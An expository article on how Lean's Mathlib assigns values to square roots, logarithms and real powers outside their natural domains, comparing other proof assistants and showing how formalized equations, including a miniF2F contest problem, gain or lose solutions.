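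The same test works when the root contains a longer expression. The equation √(x − 3) = 2 forces x − 3 to equal 4, so the formalizer need not add x ≥ 3. For √(x − 3) ≤ 2 the condition is needed, because without it every x below 3 would also satisfy the inequality.

If an equation or inequality also contains x outside the root, any negative x that satisfies it with √x replaced by 0 is a spurious solution. For instance, √x = x + 4 ordinarily has no real solution, but in Mathlib it holds at x = −4 because both sides are 0. The inequality x < √x ordinarily means 0 < x < 1, but in Mathlib it holds for every x < 1 except 0 (`lt_sqrt_self_iff`).

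If √x + √y = 5, then at least one of x and y is positive, but the other can be negative, as with x = 25 and y = −1. But if √x · √y = 6, both must be positive, because otherwise at least one root would be 0 and so would the product.

No condition on log x alone can guard itself like this, since −x is a solution whenever x is.

### The alternatives for √(−4)

Mathlib's contributors considered other values for the square root in April 2020, after Gouezel proposed log |x| for the logarithm. Carneiro wondered whether the square root should follow the same pattern, which would make √(−4) = √4 = 2. Kenny Lau asked whether √(−4) should be −2 or 2. Carneiro thought only 0 and 2 were reasonable, and Lau replied that −2 would keep the function monotonic.

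Only Lau argued explicitly for a particular value. The case for 2 rested on the analogy with log |x|, and nobody in the exchange gave a reason for 0. One reason is that 0 fits the pattern Myers later pointed out, since the principal complex square root of −4 is 2i, whose real part is 0. Mathlib also gives 0 for (−4)^(1/2).

If the product law √(xy) = √x · √y held for all real x and y, the square root of a negative number could not be 0. Since (−1)(−1) = 1, the square of √(−1) would be 1, so √(−1) would be 1 or −1. Since −x = (−1) · x, we would then have √(−x) = √(−1) · √x for positive x. Only two extensions of the square root to negative numbers therefore satisfy the law, one with √(−4) = 2 and the other with √(−4) = −2. The table compares these with Mathlib's choice, and "yes" means that the statement holds for all real x and y.

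| Statement | √(−4) = 0 | √(−4) = 2 | √(−4) = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(xy) = √x · √y | no | yes | yes |
| x ≤ y implies √x ≤ √y | yes | no | yes |
| x < y implies √x < √y | no | no | yes |
| √x ≥ 0 | yes | yes | no |
| x/√x = √x | yes | no | no |
| √x = 2 implies x = 4 | yes | no | yes |

Defining √(−4) as −2 preserves the most order and product laws, but it makes a square root negative and gives √x = −2 the spurious solution x = −4. Defining it as 2 gives √x = 2 the same spurious solution. If the square root of every negative number is 0, √x = c gains no solutions for nonzero c, but √x = 0 gains infinitely many.

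Damiano Testa compared two of these conventions for Abramov. If √x means √|x|, then (√x)² = |x| for every real x, whereas Mathlib's convention gives (√x)² = max(x, 0). The two conventions agree on the nonnegative numbers, and the choice only affects which other theorems one can prove.

Contributors still disagreed in 2024 about whether the value at negative numbers was merely junk. In the discussion that Kudryashov had started, Michael Stoll opposed using the √ sign for `Nat.sqrt`, which rounds the square root of a natural number down, so that `Nat.sqrt 10` is 3. He objected that the result is usually not a square root. Eric Wieser replied that `Real.sqrt r` isn't a square root of r either when r is negative. Stoll saw a difference, because he had deliberately used rounded roots in informal mathematics but had never used roots of negative reals. Dillies thought roots of negative reals were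 also meaningful and useful.

Oliver Nash gave a more practical defence in his reply to Abramov. In conversation, he might say that the square root of the trace of AᵗA is an integer, and only later justify that the trace is nonnegative. A total square root lets a Lean user do the same, stating the claim before proving that the trace is nonnegative.

### Square roots in other proof assistants

Rocq gives the same value as Lean. In version 8.9 of its standard library, when the system was still called Coq, `sqrt` returns 0 if x is negative. Otherwise it passes x, with a proof that x is nonnegative, to `Rsqrt`, which accepts only nonnegative numbers. A comment in Coq's *R_sqrt.v* (2004) describes `sqrt` as a continuous extension of `Rsqrt` to all real numbers.

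In Isabelle/HOL, √(−4) is −2. *Theory NthRoot* defines the nth root, for n > 0, as the inverse of the function that sends y to |y|ⁿ with the sign of y. For n = 3 this function is y³, so the cube root of −8 is −2, as in ordinary mathematics. For n = 2 it sends −2 to −4, so the square root of −4 is −2. According to the file, this convention makes it possible to omit side conditions from many theorems.

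The product law, strict monotonicity and the equivalence between √x = 0 and x = 0 therefore hold in Isabelle without hypotheses. The equivalence fails in Lean for negative x. In Isabelle, 0 ≤ √x also works as a guard because it holds exactly when 0 ≤ x, whereas in Lean it holds for every real x. However, the identity x/√x = √x requires 0 ≤ x in Isabelle but holds unconditionally in Lean.

Isabelle adopted this convention in May 2007. Its earlier definition used the operator "the u such that" and left the square root of a negative number unspecified. huffman (2006), in *move root and sqrt stuff from Transcendental to NthRoot*, had moved that definition to its present file. In the release note for the 2007 change, huffman (2007), in *root and sqrt on negative inputs*, reported that many lemmas no longer had nonnegativity conditions, so the simplifier could solve more goals automatically, and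 warned that older proofs might break.

Lean thus agrees with Rocq on √(−4) but not on the logarithm of −5, while with Isabelle it is the other way round.

In HOL Light, another proof assistant of the HOL family, the square root of a negative number was unspecified under the definition given in *HOL* (Harrison, Slind and Arthan, 2006). That definition takes √x to be some real u with u² = x, where u must be positive if x is. It picks u with a choice operator, which returns an object satisfying a given condition if one exists, and an unspecified object of the right type otherwise. No real u satisfies u² = −4, so √(−4) is a real number that nobody can prove to be 0, 2 or −2.

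Some facts about these unspecified values can still be proved. For every negative x, the condition on u is false for all u, so the choice operator is applied to the same condition and returns the same number. Therefore √(−1) = √(−4), even though the common value is unknown. But the claim that √x = 2 implies x = 4 for every real x can be neither proved nor refuted from this definition, because the unknown value might or might not be 2.

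## Real powers with a zero or negative base

For nonnegative x, the square root of x is the power x^(1/2). Mathlib also has a general power function, `Real.rpow` (*rpow* for short), which takes a real base and a real exponent and is written `x ^ y`. In ordinary mathematics, a positive number can be raised to any real power, and a negative number to any integer power. Conventions differ for fractional powers of negative numbers. Many school books take (−8)^(1/3) to be −2, while analysis texts usually allow only integer exponents on a negative base. Under either convention, (−8)^π has no real value. Mathlib's *rpow* is defined in all these cases, and it gives (−8)^(1/3) the value 1.

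### From the complex power to a cosine

Mathlib's *Power function on ℝ* defines rpow as the real part of a complex power:

```lean
x ^ y = ((x : ℂ) ^ (y : ℂ)).re
```

The right side converts both numbers to complex numbers, takes the power there and keeps the real part. Mathlib's *Power function on ℂ* defines the complex power x^y as exp(y log x) for nonzero x, where log is the complex logarithm. If x is 0, the power is 1 when y is 0 and 0 otherwise.

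For negative x, the complex logarithm is log |x| + πi. The real values then follow from the identity exp(a + bi) = exp(a) · (cos b + i sin b) for real a and b.

If x is positive, everything in exp(y log x) is real, and rpow is the ordinary power. If x is 0, the special rule applies, so 0^0 = 1 and 0^y = 0 for every other y, including negative y. If x is negative, then y times the logarithm of x is y log |x| + πyi. Its exponential is |x|^y · (cos πy + i sin πy), and the real part is

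x^y = |x|^y · cos(πy).

Mathlib's lemma for a negative base is `rpow_def_of_neg`. Its documentation writes the formula as exp(y log x) cos(πy), where log is the real logarithm, which ignores the minus sign of x. Kenny Lau, an experienced user, misread this formula in the discussion Gu (2025) started, *cube root of 8 is equal to 2*. He took log(−8) to be the complex logarithm, log 8 + πi, and so included the angle π/3 twice, once in the logarithm and once in the cosine. He concluded that (−8)^(1/3) was 1/2, and Eric Wieser gave the correct value, 1.

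### Worked values

For (−8)^(1/3), the formula gives 2 · cos(π/3) = 2 · ½ = 1. The number −8 has three complex cube roots: −2, 1 + √3i and 1 − √3i. The complex power is 1 + √3i, and rpow returns its real part, 1.

For (−8)^(2/3), the formula gives 4 · cos(2π/3) = 4 · (−½) = −2, whereas squaring the cube root −2 gives the school value, 4. The signs also differ at exponent 1/3, where rpow is positive and the school value is negative.

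In Mathlib, (−4)^(1/2) is 2 · cos(π/2) = 0, which agrees with `Real.sqrt (-4)`. By Mathlib's lemma `sqrt_eq_rpow`, √x = x^(1/2) for every real x. A negative number to the power y is 0 exactly when cos(πy) = 0, which happens when y is half of an odd integer, so (−4)^(3/2) is also 0.

Most other fractional exponents give less simple values. Tang (2025), in *How to prove this equation(x>0, Odd n, (-x)^(1/n)=-x^(1/n))?*, wanted to show that (−x)^(1/5) = −x^(1/5) for positive x. Aaron Liu answered with a Lean proof that the left side is x^(1/5) · cos(π/5). At x = 32, Tang's equation would give −2, but Mathlib's value is 2 cos(π/5) ≈ 1.618.

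When the exponent is an integer n, cos(πn) = (−1)ⁿ, so for negative x the formula gives |x|ⁿ · (−1)ⁿ = xⁿ. For example, (−2)³ is 8 · cos(3π) = −8. The lemmas `rpow_natCast` and `rpow_intCast` state that rpow agrees with the ordinary power for natural and integer exponents, for every real x. A power of a negative number is therefore a junk value only when the exponent is not an integer.

### Zero as a base

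Mathlib also sets 0^0 = 1 to agree with ordinary powers. A natural-number power is a repeated product, and a product of no factors is 1. Mathlib can then state x^0 = 1 for every real x, including 0. Continuity does not determine the value, since x^0 is 1 for every positive x while 0^y is 0 for every positive y.

Negative powers of 0 follow the convention for division. Since 0⁻¹ = 0 in Mathlib, 0^(−1) must also be 0 for the two notations to agree, even though x^(−1) grows without bound as x approaches 0 from above.

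Metamath has the same values. Its logarithm has no value at 0, so *Definition df-cxp* (Carneiro, 2014) handles base 0 separately, as Mathlib's complex power does. According to a note there, negative powers of 0 should properly be undefined, and giving them a value simplifies the function's domain. The note doesn't include 0^0 among the values that should be undefined.

In a type that contains ∞, the limit can serve as the value. Mathlib's *Power function on ℝ≥0 and ℝ≥0∞* includes a power function on the nonnegative reals and ∞, where 0^y is ∞ for negative y and 0^0 is still 1.

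### The power laws

The laws `x^(y+z) = x^y * x^z`, `x^(y*z) = (x^y)^z` and `(x*y)^z = x^z * y^z` all hold for positive bases, but each can fail for negative ones. The table lists them with some related Mathlib lemmas, whose names begin with `Real.`, and gives both sides of each law at a point where it fails.

| Hypothesis | Lemma | Law | Counterexample without the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 < x | `rpow_add` | x^(y + z) = x^y · x^z | x = −1, y = z = 1/2: −1 and 0 |
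| 0 ≤ x | `rpow_mul` | x^(yz) = (x^y)^z | x = −1, y = 2, z = 1/2: −1 and 1 |
| 0 ≤ x and 0 ≤ y | `mul_rpow` | (xy)^z = x^z · y^z | x = y = −8, z = 1/3: 4 and 1 |
| 0 ≤ x | `rpow_neg` | x^(−y) = (x^y)⁻¹ | x = −8, y = 1/3: 1/4 and 1 |
| 0 < x | `log_rpow` | log(x^y) = y · log x | x = −8, y = 1/3: 0 and log 2 |
| 0 ≤ x and 0 ≤ z | `rpow_le_rpow` | if x ≤ y then x^z ≤ y^z | x = −8, y = 0, z = 1/3: 1 and 0 |

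**Adding exponents.** The law x^(y + z) = x^y · x^z also fails at base 0. With exponents 1 and −1, the left side is 0^0 = 1 and the right side is 0 · 0 = 0. At base 0 the law can fail only when the exponents add up to 0, so Mathlib has a second version, `rpow_add'`, which allows x = 0 but requires y + z ≠ 0. A third version, `rpow_add_of_nonneg`, requires both exponents to be nonnegative instead. Without these conditions, x^y · x^z is still at most x^(y + z) for every x ≥ 0.

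For negative x, the formula for the cosine of a sum shows exactly when the law holds:

x^(y + z) = x^y · x^z − |x|^(y + z) · sin(πy) · sin(πz).

The last term is zero exactly when at least one of y and z is an integer. This is why Mathlib's lemma `rpow_add_intCast`, in which one exponent is an integer, requires only x ≠ 0. For example, (−8)^(4/3) = (−8)^(1/3) · (−8) = −8, and calculating it directly as 16 · cos(4π/3) also gives −8.

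The complex power satisfies the law x^(y+z) = x^y · x^z for every nonzero base. For base −1 and exponents 1/2 and 1/2, both powers are i, and their product is −1, as the law requires. rpow takes the real part of each complex power, which is 0 here, so the product is 0 instead of −1. The law fails for rpow because the real part of a product is generally not the product of the real parts.

**Multiplying exponents.** The law in the table fails because squaring −1 loses the sign. The left side is (−1)^1 = −1, while ((−1)²)^(1/2) = 1^(1/2) = 1. Cubing keeps the sign, and Maguire (2021), in *Cube root of cubic is id?*, expected the law to hold for a cube followed by a cube root. Maguire was trying to prove that the function 2x³ + 1 takes different values at different real numbers, and planned to recover x from x³ by taking the power 1/3.

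Bryan Gin-ge Chen proved in Lean that (z³)^(1/3) = −z/2 for negative z. For example, z = −2 gives (−8)^(1/3) = 1. Maguire proposed adding the desired equation as an axiom. Mario Carneiro warned that this would make Lean inconsistent, since the equation is provably false. At z = −1 the axiom would give 1/2 = −1, from which any statement could be proved. The original claim about 2x³ + 1 is true, and Commelin proved it with natural-number powers.

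In *How to prove (x^ (1/3 : ℝ))^(3:ℝ) = x*, RedPig (2025) asked about the operations in the opposite order. For negative x, x^(1/3) is |x|^(1/3)/2, and its cube is |x|/8. Bohan Lyu gave the counterexample x = −1, where the result is 1/8. He also proved that with complex powers, (x^(1/3))^3 = x for every complex x. Here too, the equation fails for rpow because it takes only the real part of the complex power.

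**Powers of a product.** The identity (xy)^z = x^z · y^z can fail when x and y are both negative. The left side is then |xy|^z because xy is positive, while the right side is |xy|^z · cos²(πz) because each factor contributes a cos(πz). The two sides are equal only when z is an integer. With x = y = −8 and z = 1/3, the left side is 64^(1/3) = 4 and the right side is 1 · 1 = 1.

The hypotheses of `mul_rpow` are stronger than necessary. If x ≥ 0 and y < 0, at most one cosine appears on each side and the law still holds, as it does for square roots. Similarly, `log_rpow` requires 0 < x but also holds at x = 0, where both sides are 0 for every y.

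**Reciprocals.** Mathlib's x^(−y) and 1/x^y can differ for negative x. At x = −8 and y = 1/3, x^(−y) is ½ · cos(−π/3) = 1/4, while 1/x^y is 1/1 = 1. Replacing 1/x^(1/3) with x^(−1/3) when formalizing a problem can therefore change its meaning. The formula x^(−y) = (x⁻¹)^y holds for all real x and y, because x⁻¹ has the same sign as x and the cosine doesn't change when its argument changes sign.

If the base has type ℝ≥0, Mathlib states the laws for multiplying exponents and for powers of products without hypotheses. The law for adding exponents, x^(y + z) = x^y * x^z, still needs x ≠ 0 or y + z ≠ 0, because 0 belongs to the type.

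### Other values for negative bases

Some power laws must fail for any real-valued power function that extends ordinary integer powers. If exponents could be added for every base, then x = x^1 = x^(1/2) · x^(1/2), so every real number would be a square. Etienne Marion pointed out to RedPig that if exponents could be multiplied, then (−1)^(1/3) = (−1)^(2/6) = ((−1)²)^(1/6) = 1. So the value taught in school, (−1)^(1/3) = −1, also conflicts with a power law that students know.

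A library can keep more of the laws if its real powers don't have to agree with integer powers. Stark (2020), in *real powers of positive reals?*, suggested a function equal to 0, or 37, at every negative base. Kevin Buzzard was happy with 0 but pointed out that integer powers of negative numbers make sense and are not 0. He found it hard to imagine that anyone would turn a negative integer exponent into a real one and expect good things to happen.

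In *Redefine `rpow`?* (October 2021), Kudryashov proposed defining a^b as exp(b log a), with the usual exceptions for a = 0. Mathlib could then define real powers before π and the inverse trigonometric functions, and lemmas about negative bases would probably be simpler. The disadvantage he listed was that Mathlib would lose some equations between real and complex powers. Buzzard liked the idea and wanted the same formula for a real base with a complex exponent, because it is the easiest to use with sums like the Riemann zeta function.

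Since the real logarithm of a equals that of |a|, the proposed definition would make a^b equal to |a|^b for every nonzero a. The law a^(b+c) = a^b · a^c would then hold for every nonzero base, and the other two laws would hold for all real bases. But a^1 would be |a|, and (−2)^3 would be 8. Gouezel objected that a^3 should be the same number whether the 3 is natural or real. He called this property "non-negotiable", and Kudryashov agreed.

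Gouezel still liked the idea of an explicit formula that avoids complex numbers, but he then noticed that the formula for the existing function contains a cosine and π, so Mathlib would need much of trigonometry first anyway. The two concluded that the change was probably not worth making, and the definition through complex numbers remained.

Gouezel defended Mathlib's definition again in 2025, after Weiyi Wang told RedPig that he had expected negative bases to give 0. Using 0 only at non-integer exponents would preserve the integer powers, but (−1)^y would then jump at every integer. In Mathlib, (−1)^y equals cos(πy), which is smooth and has the right values at integers.

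A few months later, in the thread that Gu had started, Lau said he would support changing Mathlib so that (−8)^(1/3) = −2. He had explained to Tang that the definition would have to test whether the real exponent is a fraction with an odd denominator. Liu asked how the result could be continuous. It couldn't be, because fractions with odd denominators and even numerators lie arbitrarily close to 1/3 and would give positive values. For example, 334/999 is about 0.3343, and (−8)^(334/999) would be about 2.004. Lau replied that nobody cares about (−8)^y as a function of y.

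His reply is reasonable for contest problems, which contain cube roots but rarely vary the exponent of a negative base. It is less convincing for a library whose users also do analysis. A note in Mathlib's documentation still mentions the idea. It suggests extending the calculation tactic `norm_num` to simplify negative numbers raised to multiples of 1/2 and 1/3, "possibly after first considering changing the junk value".

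Users can define the real cube root themselves without such a change. Carneiro suggested that Maguire define it by cases, as x^(1/3) for x ≥ 0 and −((−x)^(1/3)) otherwise. Jireh Loreaux gave RedPig a version without cases, sign(x) · |x|^(1/3), where sign(x) is 1, 0 or −1. Buzzard preferred this version because library lemmas about signs and absolute values apply to it directly.

Rocq uses the definition that Gouezel rejected for Lean. Its `Rpower x y` is exp(y · ln x), and `ln` is 0 for every x ≤ 0, so the power is exp(0) = 1 at every zero or negative base, and even 0^2 is 1. The laws x^(y+z) = x^y · x^z and (x^y)^z = x^(y·z) hold in Rocq without hypotheses. The product law (x·y)^z = x^z · y^z requires x and y to be positive, because if both were negative, the right side would be 1 · 1 and the left side would be an ordinary power of a positive number. The equation x^(1/2) = √x also requires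 x > 0, because at x = −4 the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.

The table shows how much the choice matters at base −8. "Real roots" is the convention Lau wanted.

| Exponent | Mathlib | exp(b log a) in Mathlib | Real roots | Rocq's `Rpower` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 2√2 ≈ 2.828 | no standard value | 1 |
| 2/3 | −2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | −8 | 8 | −8 | 1 |
| 2 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 1 |
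| 3 | −512 | 512 | −512 | 1 |

Lean and Rocq agree that (−8)^(1/3) is 1, but only by coincidence. At base −27, Mathlib's value is 3/2 and Rocq's is still 1.

### An exponent that Lean reads as zero

A formal cube root can also go wrong at positive bases, for a reason that has nothing to do with junk values of rpow. Lean uses the symbol `^` for several functions, including one from a real base and a natural exponent and one from a real base and a real exponent. The type of the exponent determines which function it means. Both of these equations are true in current Lean:

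```lean
(8 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 3) = 1
(8 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 3 : ℝ) = 2
```

The first line doesn't specify the exponent's type, so Lean treats 1 and 3 as natural numbers. Division of natural numbers rounds down, so 1/3 is 0, and 8^0 is 1. The annotation `: ℝ` in the second line makes the exponent the real number one third.

During elaboration, Lean fills in types that the user has left out. For most arithmetic operations, it looks for one type that suits both operands. According to Lean's *Auxiliary elaboration functions*, only the base of a power takes part in this search, because the exponent can have an unrelated type. The rule exists so that, for real `x`, `x ^ 2` means a real number raised to a natural power, which is usually what people want.

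Other fractions go wrong in the same way. Without an annotation, `x ^ (2 / 3)` is x^0 = 1, `x ^ (3 / 2)` is x^1 = x and `x ^ (5 / 2)` is x². If n is a natural number greater than 1, `x ^ (1 / n)` is 1. A guard such as 0 < x does not help, because the error is in the exponent. The annotation has to be inside the exponent, since annotating the whole power, as in `(x ^ (1 / 3) : ℝ)`, only gives the type of the result.

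In *Real.cos -1*, a discussion begun by Buzzard (2023), a user called Utensil Song was puzzled that `norm_num` could disprove √2 = 2^(1/2). Buzzard explained that the 1/2 was a natural number. It therefore equalled 0, so the statement meant √2 = 1, and `norm_num` was right to reject it.

Lean has not always read exponents this way. In January 2021, when Mathlib still used Lean 3, Carneiro warned Maguire that an exponent without a type would default to a natural number, making 1/3 equal 0. Early versions of Lean 4 instead gave the exponent the type of the base. In *Real^Nat should not be interpreted as Real^Real*, Chen (2023) reported in September that Lean read the exponent in `(2 : ℝ) ^ 2` as a real number. The value was still 4, but the same behaviour with complex numbers stopped `polyrith`, a tactic that looks for polynomial identities, from solving a textbook exercise.

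Many Mathlib files contained a local workaround. In *addressing lean4#2220 (HPow elaboration)*, Miller (August 2023) tested a general solution that lets the exponent's type differ from the base's. Miller (November 2023) proposed this solution for Lean itself in *RFC for fixing lean4#2220* and described it as technically a breaking change. Contributors were already using the new version in early December.

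A statement written for an early version of Lean 4 may therefore have used `x ^ (1 / 3)` to mean a real cube root, but the expression now means `x ^ 0`. Lean gives no error because both readings type-check. Hovering over the exponent in an editor shows its type.

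## Equations that gain or lose solutions

To formalize a problem of the form "solve this equation", people usually write the equation as a hypothesis and the answer as the goal. The theorem is then true only if every real number that satisfies the equation in Mathlib fits the answer, including numbers outside the natural domain. Anyone can find these numbers by hand in four steps:

1. Find where the argument of each logarithm, root or power (the expression inside it) is zero, and cut the real line at those points.
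2. On each piece, replace each function with its Mathlib value for an argument of that sign.
3. Solve the ordinary equation that results, and keep only the solutions that lie in the piece.
4. Compare all the solutions with the intended answer.

Step 2 needs only the values in this table, where a is the argument.

| Expression | a > 0 | a = 0 | a < 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log a | log a | 0 | log(−a) |
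| √a | √a | 0 | 0 |
| a^y with y ≠ 0 | a^y | 0 | (−a)^y · cos(πy) |

If the equation contains a fraction, the points where its denominator is zero need separate treatment too, because the fraction is 0 there.

An equation built from logarithms, square roots and ordinary arithmetic can gain solutions in Lean but never lose any. Each intended solution lies in the natural domain, where Mathlib's functions have their usual values, so it still satisfies the equation. An equation with fractional powers can lose solutions, because many school books give these powers values at negative numbers that disagree with Mathlib's.

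### Logarithms and the discarded root

On paper, log x + log(x + 3) = log 4 has one solution. Combining the logarithms gives x(x + 3) = 4, which has the roots 1 and −4, and students discard −4 because it has no logarithm. A direct formalization reads:

```lean
theorem log_sum (x : ℝ)
    (h : Real.log x + Real.log (x + 3) = Real.log 4) :
    x = 1 := by
  sorry
```

The two arguments are zero at 0 and −3, which leaves three intervals and two single points to check.

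- For x > 0, both logarithms are ordinary, and the only solution is 1.
- For −3 < x < 0, log x becomes log(−x), so the equation is −x(x + 3) = 4. The left side is never more than 9/4 and there is no solution.
- For x < −3, both arguments change sign. The product (−x)(−x − 3) equals x(x + 3), so the quadratic is the same as before, and its root −4 lies in this piece.
- At x = 0 and x = −3, the left side of the original equation is log 3, so neither point is a solution.

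In Mathlib the solutions are therefore 1 and −4, and the theorem is false. Students discard the root −4, but in Mathlib it is a solution because the left side at −4 is log(−4) + log(−1) = log 4 + 0.

This suggests solving the equation as at school and then putting the discarded roots back. That works here but can miss solutions if the right side changes. The next table gives the Mathlib solutions of log x + log(x + 3) = log c in each piece, rounded to three decimals. Only the solution in the last column is valid when log is defined only for positive numbers.

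| c | x < −3 | x = −3 | −3 < x < 0 | x = 0 | x > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 | no | none | no | 1 |
| 3 | −3.791 | yes | none | yes | 0.791 |
| 2 | −3.562 | no | −2 and −1 | no | 0.562 |

In Mathlib, the equation log x + log(x + 3) = log c has four solutions for c = 2 and four for c = 3, but the school quadratic x(x + 3) = c gives only two of them in each case. For c = 2, the roots of the quadratic are about 0.562 and −3.562. The other two solutions are −1 and −2, since log(−1) + log 2 and log(−2) + log 1 both equal log 2. For c = 3, the other two are 0 and −3, because Mathlib sets log 0 = 0.

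The guard 0 < x removes every spurious solution in the table, because x + 3 is then positive too.

On paper, the equation log(x(x + 3)) = log 4 has the solutions 1 and −4, because its only argument, x(x + 3), is 4 at both. In Mathlib, this equation and the original one have the same two solutions. A formalizer who writes two logarithms where the source has one, or one where it has two, therefore gets an equivalent hypothesis, even though the two equations have different solutions on paper.

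### Square roots and a whole interval of solutions

The equation √(x − 5) = √(2 − x) has no solution on paper, since x would have to be at least 5 and at most 2. A formalizer can express "no solution" with the goal `False`, which means that the hypothesis leads to a contradiction:

```lean
theorem no_root (x : ℝ)
    (h : Real.sqrt (x - 5) = Real.sqrt (2 - x)) :
    False := by
  sorry
```

The arguments of the left and right square roots are zero at x = 5 and x = 2, respectively. Mathlib's square root is 0 at zero and at negative numbers, so these points don't need separate cases. For x < 2, the left side is 0 and the right side is positive. For x > 5, the left side is positive and the right side is 0. From 2 to 5 inclusive, both arguments are at most 0, so both roots are 0 and the equation holds. Its solution set in Mathlib is therefore [2, 5], and the theorem is false.

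Squaring both sides of √(x − 5) = √(2 − x) gives x − 5 = 2 − x, so x = 7/2. Students discard that number because √(−3/2) is undefined in the reals. In Lean, every number in the interval [2, 5] is a solution, including 7/2, but squaring misses the others.

By contrast, √x = x − 2 keeps its single solution, x = 4. For x < 0 the equation becomes 0 = x − 2, which has no negative solution. For x ≥ 0, squaring gives x² − 5x + 4 = 0, with roots 1 and 4. Only 4 satisfies the original equation, because √4 = 4 − 2 but √1 ≠ 1 − 2.

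Students would discard 1 when solving √x = x − 2 and −4 when solving the logarithmic equation. At 1, both sides of √x = x − 2 are defined but unequal (1 and −1), so 1 is not a solution in Lean either. At −4, the left side of the logarithmic equation is ordinarily undefined, but Mathlib gives it a value. A discarded root can become a solution in Lean only if students discard it because an expression is undefined.

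A root discarded on paper is not always a solution in Lean. The equation √x · √(x + 3) = 2 also leads to x(x + 3) = 4, and students discard −4 for the same reason as before. In Lean, √x is 0 for every negative x, so substituting −4 gives 0 = 2, which is false. The only solution is 1, and no guard is needed.

### Powers that gain one answer and lose another

For a negative x, Mathlib's x^(1/3) is half the ordinary cube root of |x|. This makes the equation x^(1/3) = 1 easy to solve. For positive x the solution is 1. At 0 the power is 0. For negative x the equation says that the cube root of |x| is 2, so x = −8. The following theorem is therefore false:

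```lean
theorem cube_root_one (x : ℝ)
    (h : x ^ ((1 : ℝ) / 3) = 1) :
    x = 1 := by
  sorry
```

Without the annotation `(1 : ℝ)`, Lean would read the exponent as 0.

The equation x^(1/3) = −2 instead loses a solution. A student who takes real cube roots of negative numbers answers −8. In Mathlib, x^(1/3) is nonnegative for every real x, so the equation has no real solution, and −8 is a *lost solution*, a number that solves the informal problem but not its formal version. The same number is a spurious solution of x^(1/3) = 1.

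The same calculation works for any right side c. If c is positive, x^(1/3) = c has the intended solution c³ and the spurious solution −8c³. If c is negative, the intended solution c³ is lost.

The equation x^(2/3) + x^(1/3) = 2, a common exercise, also loses a solution in Lean. Students substitute u for x^(1/3) and get u² + u − 2 = 0, with roots 1 and −2, so x is 1 or −8. In Lean, only x = 1 is a solution. For negative x, let t be the cube root of |x|. The two powers are then −t²/2 and t/2, and the equation becomes t² − t + 4 = 0, which has no real solution. At x = −8, the left side is −2 + 1 = −1.

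A guard such as 0 ≤ x can remove a spurious solution but cannot restore a lost one. Adding it to this exercise would leave −8 excluded. Including −8 requires replacing the power with a real cube root.

Guards can even remove answers that Mathlib gets right. Consider a puzzle with the unknown in both the base and the exponent:

(x² − 5x + 5)^(x² − 11x + 30) = 1.

In ordinary mathematics, the power equals 1 in three cases. The base is 1 at x = 1 and x = 4. The exponent is 0 at x = 5 and x = 6, where the base is not 0. At x = 2 and x = 3, the base is −1 and the exponent is even (12 and 6). The solutions are therefore the integers from 1 to 6, and all of them remain solutions with Mathlib's real power, which agrees with the ordinary power at integer exponents.

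Between x = 2 and x = 3, though, the base is negative and the exponent falls continuously from 12 to 6. Mathlib still gives the power a value throughout this interval, and that value changes continuously. It is greater than 1 where the exponent is 10 or 8 and negative where the exponent is 11, 9 or 7, so it must equal 1 somewhere between each consecutive pair of these exponents. The equation therefore has at least four spurious solutions, one of them near x = 2.230. Requiring the base to be positive would remove them all, but it would also remove the correct solutions 2 and 3.

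### The contest problem with two values of n

A documented example comes from miniF2F, a benchmark for theorem provers that consists of 488 formalized problems, many from high-school contests and olympiads. Problem 10 of the 2020 AMC 12A, an American high-school contest, is about the unique positive integer n with

log₂(log₁₆ n) = log₄(log₄ n),

and students have to find the sum of its digits. The standard solution sets u = log₄ n. Then log₁₆ n is u/2, and the equation becomes log₂ u − 1 = ½ log₂ u. This gives log₂ u = 2, so u = 4 and n = 4⁴ = 256. The digit sum is 13. In slightly shortened notation, the miniF2F version reads:

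```lean
open Real in
theorem amc12a_2020_p10 (n : ℕ) (h₀ : 0 < n)
    (h₁ : logb 2 (logb 16 n) = logb 4 (logb 4 n)) :
    (Nat.digits 10 n).sum = 13 := by
  sorry
```

The statement assumes 0 < n, which ensures only that the inner logarithms are defined. At n = 1 both inner logarithms are 0, so on paper the outer logarithms are undefined. In Mathlib, `Real.logb 2 0` and `Real.logb 4 0` are both 0, so n = 1 satisfies the equation in the hypothesis. The digit sum of 1 is 1, not the value in the conclusion, so the theorem is false.

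In *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) report the error, which they came across while testing a prover called DSP+. In DSP+, a language model first drafts the proof as a list of short calculations. A second model translates each calculation into a Lean subgoal and names the earlier facts that should support it. A third model and a search program then try to prove each subgoal. A subgoal they cannot prove stays in the file as `sorry`, so the output of a failed attempt shows which steps were left unproved.

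For this problem the system produced 12 subgoals and left two of them unproved, steps 4 and 9. With u for `Real.logb 4 n`, the relevant part of the argument was:

| Step | Equation | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | log₂(u/2) = log₄ u | yes |
| 4 | log₂ u − log₂ 2 = log₄ u | no |
| 8 | log₂ u = 2 | yes |
| 9 | u = 4 | no |

Step 4 splits the logarithm of a quotient. Mathlib's lemma for this, `Real.logb_div`, requires the numerator and the denominator to be nonzero, so the prover needed u ≠ 0. Cao and colleagues explain that a human would take this for granted because u is inside a logarithm, but in Lean u could still be 0. They then tried n = 1, where u is 0, and confirmed with a one-line Lean proof that the original equation holds there. At n = 1, step 3 reduces to 0 = 0 and step 4 to −1 = 0, so no prover could have derived step 4 from the hypotheses.

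Step 9 failed for a different reason. It follows from step 8, but the prover did not find the argument in that attempt. In Mathlib, log₂ u = 2 allows both u = 4 and u = −4, and Cao and colleagues point out that a proof has to exclude the second value. This is possible because n is a positive integer, so log₄ n is at least 0. An unproved subgoal is only a clue that a statement might be wrong, and here it took a concrete counterexample to settle the question. The clue was still useful, because when a prover fails on the whole theorem, it is hard to tell whether the statement is false or just difficult.

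Cao and colleagues' corrected version replaces 0 < n with 1 < n. Both inner logarithms are then positive, so all four logarithms have arguments in the natural domain, and 256 is the only solution left.

### All seven real solutions

If n is replaced by a real variable x, the equation has more solutions than the two values of n. Let u be Mathlib's log₄ x. Mathlib defines log_b x as log x / log b, and log 16 = 2 log 4, so Mathlib's log₁₆ x is u/2 for every real x. The equation therefore becomes log₂(u/2) = log₄ u, which can be solved by cases on the sign of u.

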